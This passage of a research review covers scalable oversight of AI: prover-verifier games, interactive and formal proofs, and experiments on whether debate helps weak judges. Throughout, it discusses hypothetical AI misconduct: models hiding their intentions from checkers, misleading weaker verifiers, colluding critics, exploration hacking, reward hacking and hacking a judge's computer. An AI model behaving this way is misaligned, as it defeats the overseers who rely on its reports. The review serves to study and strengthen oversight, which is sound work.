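Kim and Lee put the accuracy of OpenAI's prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The difference is called the legibility tax. One likely cause is that a language model works towards an answer by writing out its reasoning, and the training pushed the prover to make that same text easy for a reader to check, whereas a mathematician would normally use scratch paper first and write up a clean proof afterwards.

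Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing the work this way, with a second model turning the first one's reasoning into a readable proof. They also saw a safety benefit, because training a model's private reasoning to satisfy a checker might teach the model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026, with three parts:

- The solver, a version of Llama-2-7b-chat, trains only to get the right answer. It doesn't change after that.
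- The translator rewrites the solver's solution. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and argues for a different one.
- The verifier, the smaller model Qwen2-1.5B, learns to tell proofs of correct answers from proofs of wrong ones.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3% accuracy.

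The accuracy figures show less than they seem to, because a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0%. The real test is whether the trained translator's proofs are easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing false proofs, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The faithful translator's proofs also became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

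The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. Accuracy in that game fell by 35 percentage points, compared with 20 at OpenAI. Kim and Lee point out that their prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, and say this could be another main cause of the drop. If so, letting a single model think privately before it writes might recover much of the lost accuracy without a translator.

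A faithful translator also has to preserve the solver's mistakes, and 43% of the solver's answers were wrong. The translation is useful if it makes those mistakes easy to see. So when the solver is wrong, the reward rule penalises faithful translations in proportion to how far their verifier scores exceed the average. Even a perfect translation would only let a reader check whether the answer is right, not see how the solver arrived at it.

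### Guarantees for every case and guarantees on average

Even if a verifier is right about 99% of programs, a prover might learn which programs make up the other 1% and submit only those. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore distinguishes a verifier's average error from its worst-case error, which is its error on the problem it handles worst. Machine learning normally reduces the average error, which is not enough to establish soundness because soundness concerns the worst case.

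Hammond and Adam-Day show that the equivalence Anil and colleagues proved between equilibria and valid proofs holds only under restrictive assumptions, such as that the prover sends a single message and always sends the same one for a given problem. When they relax these assumptions, a game can reach equilibrium without producing a valid proof system. In their version, the verifier can ask questions over several rounds, and both players' rewards depend on the worst case. They prove that a pair of strategies in this game is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

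The additional rounds also let the verifier settle more problems in principle. With one message, it can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With many rounds and one prover, it can settle problems in PSPACE, the same class as debate. With two provers that can't communicate, it can settle problems in the even larger class NEXP, because it can check their answers against each other.

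Training a network to meet these standards is much harder than defining them, because nobody can test a verifier on every problem. One option is to train on a sample and hope that the problems are regular enough for good average performance to carry over to the worst case. Another is to add a third player that searches for problems where the verifier fails. Hammond and Adam-Day analysed both options but did not use the more advanced training methods in their experiments.

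In their larger experiment, the verifier had to judge whether a Python program did what its description required. They took human-written solutions to coding problems and had a model insert subtle bugs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. The multi-round games with one or two provers improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier that trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Under most of the protocols, the verifier misjudged fewer programs this way than the one that trained alone, and it misjudged the fewest in the game with two provers.

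Part of the 11% may be due to a weak baseline. The training used only conversations in which the verifier had answered correctly, which made the lone verifier less and less likely to accept anything. When the researchers corrected for this, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose considerably, while the interactive protocols showed small, mixed changes. Every protocol's worst-case performance improved, and debate did particularly well. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety in their current form. They add that the training partly teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it could also use on people.

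#### Checkers written by hand

The alternative is to train only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), the verifier is an ordinary algorithm that people have written and proved sound. As an experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was right.

Such a proof can be very short. Suppose the model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier first confirms that 18 divides both numbers. It then checks the equation, which shows that any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so none can be larger. No prover can pass both checks with a wrong answer, even if it has a complete description of how the verifier works.

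Amit and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every prover, while the model's ability to prove its answers is measured only on average over some set of questions. If the model produces an accepted proof for at least a share β of those questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, then the model is correct on at least β − *s* of them. With β at 95% and *s* at 1%, the model is correct on at least 94%.

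A guarantee about each answer is more useful to a user than average accuracy. If a model is right 94% of the time, the user still doesn't know which answers to distrust. With a sound verifier, the user can check the answer they need and discard it if the check fails. The model may still fail to answer, or fail to prove a correct answer, but the verifier will rarely accept a wrong one. Verifiers that learn from examples, like those of Kirchner and colleagues, don't provide this guarantee.

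Amit and colleagues train the model either on transcripts of successful proofs or by rewarding it when the verifier accepts its proof. They consider reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now a standard way to train reasoning models, to be a form of the second approach.

### Proof-like exchanges after training

Two related papers from 2026 apply the structure of interactive proofs to models that are already trained. In *Trust but Verify*, the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can each be checked separately. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The system reports an answer with confidence only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed its answer.

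The researchers tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The system reported 77% of its answers with confidence, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the rest. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, it reported only 43% of its answers with confidence, but 97.6% of those were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, this gap in accuracy could disappear with weaker pairs of models, and sometimes the rejected answers were more accurate than the accepted ones. A verifier that doesn't know the subject can't choose good challenges or judge the replies.

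Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make a person the verifier and ask how many checks are enough. The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the reviewer divides the score by the highest probability with which a false claim could have passed. A single failure ends the review. To accept at most 5% of false claims, the reviewer requires a score of 20. For a false claim, the risk of failing a check offsets the gain from passing one, so the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however the AI adapts its replies.

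The number of checks needed depends heavily on the kind of claim. Suppose an AI has drawn up a conference schedule that must satisfy 50 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If a single requirement fails, each check has a 98% chance of missing it. The organiser would need 149 random checks to bring the chance of missing the failure below 1 in 20, so it would be quicker to check all 50 requirements.

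Checking the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers) is much easier. The reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first, and compares the result with the claimed product times the same column. If the product is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five passes give a score of 32. This works because a single wrong entry affects many possible checks, whereas a single clash in a schedule affects only one. Good proof systems rewrite a claim so that an error anywhere is likely to show up in a random check.

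Zhang and colleagues also account for mistakes by the reviewer. In one example, they assume that a person would multiply the matrices directly without error 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong product could be up to 6.2%. With the same total effort, a reviewer who makes five random checks has at most a 3.3% risk of accepting a wrong product and still accepts a correct one at least 91% of the time. This advantage disappears if they halve the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication. They have not measured any of these error rates in people, and their simulations used language models in both roles.

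### Learned verifiers and exact ones

Learned verifiers can read ordinary language, so they are useful well beyond arithmetic. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) trained a model to grade written mathematical proofs and used the grades as the reward for a model that writes them. Another check tested whether the flaws the grader reported were real. As the proof-writing model improved, the researchers used more computing power to grade difficult proofs and trained the grader on the results. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for university students. These proofs are much harder than the grade-school problems of 2024, but the grader was as large as the model it graded, so the result provides little evidence about whether a weak verifier can supervise a strong prover.

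An exact verifier can be far weaker than the prover. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step against fixed rules of logic. The checking program needs no mathematical insight, and rhetoric cannot influence it. Amit and colleagues treat models that write proofs in Lean as a special case of their framework.

A striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized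 Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) later reported that his own computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version. No mathematician could have read 17 million lines in a day, but because a computer could check them, nobody had to trust Claude.

Exact checking also works for some properties of software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. It sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first. Few projects used to attempt such proofs because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

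Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to check that this statement says what people meant. A familiar-looking formula can mean something slightly different in Lean than in a textbook. For counting numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and it also defines division by zero as 0. A prover trained to succeed might therefore prove an easier theorem than the one intended. Zhang and colleagues note the same risk in systems that translate informal arguments into formal ones.

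This last check is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement takes only a few lines, and its definitions come from mathematics that experts have studied for more than a century. Software is harder, because nobody has a complete definition of "secure". One of Anthropic's results, on a library for RISC-V computer chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and a program it does cover could still compute the wrong result. The more people want to know about a system, the longer the formal statement somebody has to read and understand, and for many questions nobody knows how to write one.

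## The case that debate rewards persuasion more than truth

When nobody can write down exactly what an AI system should prove, its reward has to depend on a judge's opinion. Critics of debate fear that training will then teach systems to win the judge over, and that an opponent will do less to prevent this than supporters hope. Some of the toughest criticism comes from debate's inventors. Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 proposal, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale.

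### Persuasion may improve faster than accuracy

A proposer can raise its reward by giving more correct answers or by making its wrong answers more convincing. On hard questions, making wrong answers more convincing may raise the reward more. For example, if a proposer gets 30% of such questions right, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, its average reward is 0.52. Learning to get 40% right would raise its reward to 0.56. Learning to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 60% of them, would raise it to 0.66.

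The gain in persuasion also weakens the incentive to be accurate. The acceptance gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so any further improvement in accuracy adds half as much reward as before. Persuasion adds more reward when the model can answer fewer questions correctly, so the danger is greatest on the questions where people most need help.

Irving compares this to the board game Go. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. As an amateur, he found that his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents. Likewise, he expects a model trained for long enough against any fixed reward to score well on it but do the actual task badly.

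Supporters can answer that the opponent in debate improves too. A convincing wrong answer has to survive a critic who is equally skilled at persuasion, and if lies are harder to defend than to refute, the critic should usually win. But the judge normally stays fixed, and both debaters can learn what sways the judge. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules determine the winner. If the judge likes a confident tone, both debaters may adopt one and the effect may cancel out, but a weakness that mainly helps the side with the false claim would still favor that side.

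A debater that is right but cannot explain why may also lose. Irving points out that people and models often reach an answer through intuition and justify it afterwards. An experienced mechanic might correctly suspect the fuel pump from the sound of an engine, then struggle to defend the diagnosis against someone with a neater theory. The best reply is that an honest debater only has to find good reasons for its answer, not report how it reached it, and true claims should usually have more good reasons behind them. Models will be able to find those reasons for some questions but not others.

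### Training may never reach the honest equilibrium

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI far more capable than people. Its launch announcement describes debate as "useless" if practical training cannot reach the game's safe equilibria.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about a cycle in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. Debaters may also never become good at honest play in the first place, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, and a good strategy may work poorly until the model has mastered it.

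Suppose a critic can either check a solution carefully or attack it in vague but confident terms. At first, careful checking finds the flaw in only one attempt out of ten. The critic wins 80% of debates when it finds the flaw and 20% when it doesn't and offers a weak critique instead, so careful checking wins 26% overall. If vague attacks win 45%, training will make them more common, and the critic will get less and less practice at careful checking, which could eventually win 80%.

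Irving describes several ways training could go. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour might move closer to it, because it helps supervise its own training and does so well. A model that starts further away might learn one reward hack after another. Some algorithms might have no good end state, so a better starting point would only delay the failure. He hopes researchers can at least find an algorithm with a good end state and start near enough to reach it.

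A proof about the equilibrium doesn't settle whether training will produce honest debaters. Prover-estimator debate has a theoretical guarantee of honesty, but one attempt to train models in it failed. In the newer protocol by Li and colleagues, a debater has no reason to abandon honesty when its opponent changes strategy. This removes one cause of cycling, so the protocol should be easier to train in that respect. The debater could still get too little practice to learn the honest strategy. Developers might reduce that risk by training the critic on solutions with planted errors before the debates begin.

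Resolution hopes to prove a stronger kind of result, called an asymptotic guarantee, which would show that a protocol reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. It does not expect to prove this for neural networks. Instead, it plans to prove such results under simplifying assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. The confidence this provides would depend on how close the match is.

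### The critic may share the proposer's blind spots

Self-play keeps the two debaters evenly matched, but it also gives them the same gaps in knowledge. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than the work of different people. They write about AI systems that do alignment research, but the point applies equally to debate. If the proposer learned a false claim from its training data, the critic probably learned it too.

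The size of the effect depends on how often the proposer and critic fail on the same questions. If a proposer makes 20 errors in 100 answers and an independent critic misses a fifth of them, four errors get past the critic. If the critic shares most of the proposer's blind spots and misses four-fifths, 16 get past. Adding more copies of the same critic would help little with errors they all tend to miss. The judge may also share these blind spots if it is an earlier model from the same developer.

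Many of a model's mistakes are lapses, which it makes on one attempt and avoids on the next, so in self-play a fresh copy of the model acting as critic may catch them. The critic also has an easier task than the solver, because it can examine a finished solution and is rewarded for finding a fault. These advantages help with slips in arithmetic, but much less with a false belief that the model holds every time.

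Developers could instead use a critic from another company. Resolution plans to do something similar in its research by having models check their work against a model from another family. But the debaters might no longer be evenly matched, and models from different companies still learn from much of the same text.

### The critic may cooperate with the proposer

An AI critic could also notice an error and keep quiet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for criticizing current approaches to AI safety, has argued since at least 2022 that setting AI systems against each other will stop working once the systems can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Copies of one model would coordinate more easily than different models, because each copy could expect the other to make the same decision.

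In self-play, a model that cared only about its total reward would lose nothing by cooperating with itself, even though the reward is zero-sum. It collects the rewards for both roles, which always add up to 1, so it averages 0.5 per role whether its critic exposes errors or ignores them.

The reply is that the training algorithm compares critiques with each other instead of using this total. In the example of the wrong sum, the critic got a much higher reward for exposing the error than for letting the answer pass. As long as the model sometimes writes the critique that exposes the error, training makes that critique more common. The model could stay silent only if it almost never tried anything else, which would be a form of exploration hacking, or if it behaved differently outside training.

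This reply works well for models that mostly do what training has reinforced. It is weaker for a model that understands its situation and has its own goals, because such a model might accept a lower reward now to protect them. Rules that let both debaters win, like those of Elasky and colleagues, may also give the critic more reason to go along with a wrong answer that the judge is likely to accept.

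A system that plans ahead could also try to win outside the rules, for example by hacking into the computer that runs the judge. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), doubts that capable systems must be this ruthless. People try to win arguments without considering every possible way to win, and he thinks the same could be true of AI systems trained by debate. He offered this as a way things might turn out well, not as a plan to rely on.

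### A single critique may do most of the work

Another sceptical view accepts that debate can help, but holds that most of its advantage over consultancy comes from giving the judge a second reading of the answer. Debate also rewards the second reader for finding fault, trains the two sides against each other and, in some versions, lets them reply to each other. On this view, a developer could get most of the benefit without these features by asking an independent model for one honest critique.

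Rewarding the critic for winning may even do some harm, because it encourages attacks on correct answers. Here is an illustration with invented figures:

| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only the faults it believes are real | 97% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Tries to win every debate | 85% | 25% | 0.60 |

The hostile critic catches more wrong answers, but it also persuades the judge to reject more correct ones. The proposer has about the same incentive to be accurate in both cases, so the contest provides no benefit.

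Current models also gain little from long exchanges. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy falls after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens of points. Kenton and colleagues trained models on a debate game with only one critique and no rebuttal, so even a clear success there would provide little evidence about the value of back-and-forth argument.

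Supporters make a strong argument that the figures in the table describe only a single moment. Once training starts, the proposer will learn to make mistakes that an unchanging critic overlooks, and the gap will shrink, so the critic has to keep learning too. Without an answer key, developers can't reward the critic for accurate criticism, because they don't know which criticisms are accurate. The contest gives them a reward to use, but that reward is only as good as the judge's verdicts. The case for the contest therefore depends on how well the judge can tell real faults from invented ones.

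Irving interprets the short exchanges differently. He expects superintelligent systems to sustain much longer arguments, so he thinks current experiments do not yet test debate under the conditions he designed it for. This is a fair reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the experiments, whether their results are weak or strong.

### Yudkowsky, Irving and Christiano on superintelligence

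Yudkowsky and Irving discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be more or less out of reach for current human institutions or any that closely resemble them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work might make a difference, followed by an in-depth discussion of scalable oversight.

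Because Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, a proof that some form of debate works would not be enough to refute it. Companies would also have to adopt the method and run it properly while competing with one another. Irving accepts that this could be difficult. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the algorithms that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that developers might be able to use a method 2 to 10 times slower only during a pause. He thinks AI development should already have slowed down, and that an agreement among fewer than ten people could slow it.

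Irving also shares some of the technical pessimism. He expects a "phase shift" when models pass human ability, because people will no longer be able to understand what they are rewarding. Nearly all the present evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in many ways. He gave Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, as an example of how training can fail to carry over. The model learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when the team then trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

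Irving thinks more capable models may generalise better, but he doesn't want to depend on it. He proposes small experiments designed to reproduce the obstacles that superintelligence would bring, along with mathematical models of how an oversight method would behave at that level. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether research can produce better methods in time, and less about whether present methods are adequate.

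Paul Christiano, who also helped write the 2018 proposal and now heads the Alignment Research Center, gave his assessment in November 2026. According to the summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly becoming more capable.

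This judgement covers every current approach, not only debate, but it doesn't rule out several approaches doing better together. If five methods each had a 30% chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 83%. Resolution reasons similarly. It knows of no single line of research that is highly likely to succeed, so it plans to pursue many at once. But the failures may not be independent. Irving says every method of scalable oversight could run into obfuscated arguments, where neither side can find the flaw.

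Handing alignment research to AI systems doesn't avoid the need for oversight either, because someone would have to judge whether the research was sound. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* names scalable oversight as one of the two leading candidates for training systems to do this research reliably. The other is generalisation, in which good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

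### The five points in dispute

The disagreement between supporters and sceptics comes down to five questions:

1. Do judges decide better after a debate? Supporters expect the exchange to expose errors that a judge would otherwise miss. On the deflationary view, one independent critique should do about as well.
2. What does training do to the debaters? If the contest works, their answers should become more accurate and the judge's acceptance gap should hold up over long training. If persuasion wins, the judge will approve more answers without more of them being correct.
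3. Can an honest debater find the flaw in a false argument? Irving thinks that most oversight experiments have been too small or too weak in other ways to reveal how serious this problem is.
4. How weak or biased can the judge be? The theorems need a judge that is reliable on each small step, while real judges have consistent weaknesses that both debaters can learn.
5. Which kinds of question can these methods cover? Someone could accept debate for mathematics and computer code, where a critic can point to a particular wrong step, and still doubt that it would work for a report on public policy.

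## Do judges decide better after a debate? Experiments without training

Researchers can test some of the disputed claims about judges without any training. They have people or existing AI models debate questions with known answers, then count how often the judge gets the answer right.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. In the first ones, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for competing answers while other people judged. Each debater had one turn in the first version and two in the second. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

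Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result with skilled human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters, unlike the judges, could read the passage. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, and Zhang and colleagues note that many consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

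*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then showed that AI debaters could help too. Quanta Magazine reported that AI judges that had not read the passage chose the right answer 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised to persuade, compared with 54% without a debate. Human judges did better than AI judges in every version of the experiment.

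### What hiding the text contributes

Hiding the passage makes debate look better because the judge starts with almost no information. Suppose the judge must decide whether a captain turned his ship around because of a fuel leak or a mutiny. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. If one debater quotes a line about the empty tank, the judge will probably get the answer right, but a search tool that found the same line would have helped just as much. The judge in these experiments can also check that quotations are genuine, so debaters can't lie by inventing them.

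By contrast, an overseer of advanced AI may often see the whole solution but struggle to tell whether it is right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read an accompanying article. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually played the debaters, and the judges were equally capable or weaker models.

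When the article was hidden, judges did better after a debate than alone, but no better than judges who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, weaker judges did little or no better after a debate than alone. Changing the number of turns made little difference. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than in earlier work.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, partly because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. A model trained to judge might make better use of the arguments.

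### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In the same experiments, debate beat consultancy on every set of questions when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but this is weaker evidence for debate than it seems.

Suppose a judge believes a fluent consultant 90% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. If researchers assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, the judge is right in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others, or 50% overall. If the consultant instead argues for its own answers, and 80% of them are correct, the same judge is right 74% of the time, even though it is no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A low score for consultancy can therefore come from how researchers assign the answers. They chose this design to imitate a worst case, in which human feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

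The researchers also tested open consultancy, where judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so the acceptance gap was about zero. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges became slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. This is an advantage of debate as a source of reward that the comparison with an unaided judge doesn't capture.

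Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue more broadly that the experiments on debate do not generalise to other methods of oversight, so it is hard to tell whether debate is the best method or only better than consultancy.

### A critic for answers the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to avoid both problems. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the proposer always defends its own answer.

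The first experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. In each pairing, the proposer and critic were the same model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same company. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics in an updated account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

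They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can overrate a judge that accepts everything. If 60.8% of answers are correct, such a judge is 60.8% accurate without checking anything. An F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers that the judge catches and the share of its "wrong" verdicts that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching one for correct answers. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.756 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.378, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

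| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
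| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat open consultancy in five of the eight rows: the larger Qwen pair on code and maths, both pairs on puzzles, and gpt-oss on maths. The gain was about 6 points for gpt-oss and about 14 to 16 points in the other four.

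The maths results look weaker when debate is compared with a judge who sees only the answer. All three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution, because the defence led them to accept more wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate only brought the score back to about where it was without the defence (0.746, against 0.750 for the answer alone). For the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain shrinks from about 15 points to 5. Even open consultancy can therefore be a weak comparison, and a developer who could withhold the proposer's defence should compare debate with the answer alone.

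The acceptance gap shows more directly how a single critique affected judging on code and puzzles. When the larger Qwen pair's judge also saw a critique, it accepted wrong programs 35 percentage points less often and correct ones about 2 points more often, which widened the gap by 37 points. For Gemini, the gap widened by 33 points. Without a critique, the Claude judge had the opposite weakness and rejected too many correct solutions. With one, it accepted correct answers 33 points more often and wrong ones 9 points more often, which widened its gap by about 25 points. For gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair on code, the gap changed by 4 points or less.

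More computing power does not seem to explain the results on code. The researchers gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, each generating and defending a solution. The larger Qwen judge improved by a statistically insignificant 2 points, and the smaller one got worse by almost 6.

#### The quality of the answer key

Faulty answer keys can distort such experiments. In an earlier test on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, debate appeared to triple the rate at which the judge accepted wrong programs, from 30% to 90%. The researchers traced the increase to faults in the tasks and their tests. An automated check of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 646.

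One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. A faulty test like this can hurt debate more than other methods, because a critic that notices the fault can truthfully say that a correct program will fail.

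### What the judge gets from the critic

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to what they call a usable advantage, which requires that the critic be the better classifier and that the judge check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

Debate helped when the critic was better at checking answers than a judge who saw only the answer. In the two code pairings where debate didn't help, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, so the judge had little to gain by listening. It was not enough for the critic to be better at checking than at solving, because all the debaters were. They solved between 60% and 74% of the code and puzzle problems, but scored between 76% and 91% as checkers.

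The researchers also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings where debate helped on code or puzzles, the judge had done so in 78% to 100% of the verdicts, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% of verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. It summarised what the critic had said instead of checking. The smaller Qwen judge showed a similar drop, from 61% to 25%.

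Even judges that appear to check may depend heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect the judge is mostly "rubber stamping". This seems too strong for the Qwen judge, because a judge that always copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. The Qwen judge rejected some bad advice, but also some good advice. In the pairings that gained on code and puzzles, the judge ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. The questions the critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder, which would lower the judge's score even if it ignored the critic.

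If a judge only matches its critic, a developer could get equally accurate labels by asking the critic directly. A separate judge is useful because the critic may not be trustworthy, but the critics in these experiments had no reason to mislead. The results therefore show how well a judge can use honest advice, without testing how well it would withstand attempts to deceive it.

In the researchers' pilot work on maths, a critic made the same mistake as the proposer. The proposer answered 300 to a problem about handing out sweets to 25 students, which didn't match the official answer. The critic repeated the argument, confirmed the arithmetic and called the derivation sound. Neither questioned the proposer's reading of the problem, which was the part that needed checking. All the pairings used models from one family, so the experiments can't show whether a critic from another company would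 have caught more errors like this.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

The gain from debate also depends on how good the judge is without it. When the researchers judged the larger Qwen pair's code debates again with the 122B model, which made the judge as strong as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The advantage shrank because the stronger judge did much better without a critic, while scores after a debate barely changed.

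Changing the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before giving a verdict. Without these instructions, the smaller judge did better in consultancy, apparently because it overruled fewer correct answers. The advantage of debate fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate for the original pair. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

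Another debate researcher, commenting on the updated account, questioned the use of macro-F1. The measure favours judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts, and consultancy makes judges say "correct" too often, so debate might score higher without making judges more discerning. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, judges who guessed at random but said "correct" as often as the real ones would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference accounts for about 1 of the 14 points.

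They also compared the formats using Youden's J, which equals the acceptance gap, and found a significant advantage for debate in all five rows where macro-F1 had shown one. The gains in plain accuracy in those rows were smaller, between 2.5 and 10.9 points.

### One critique or a whole debate

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For the three pairings that improved on code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the answer and the first critique. On maths, the weakest pair scored 5 points lower with the full debate than with one critique.

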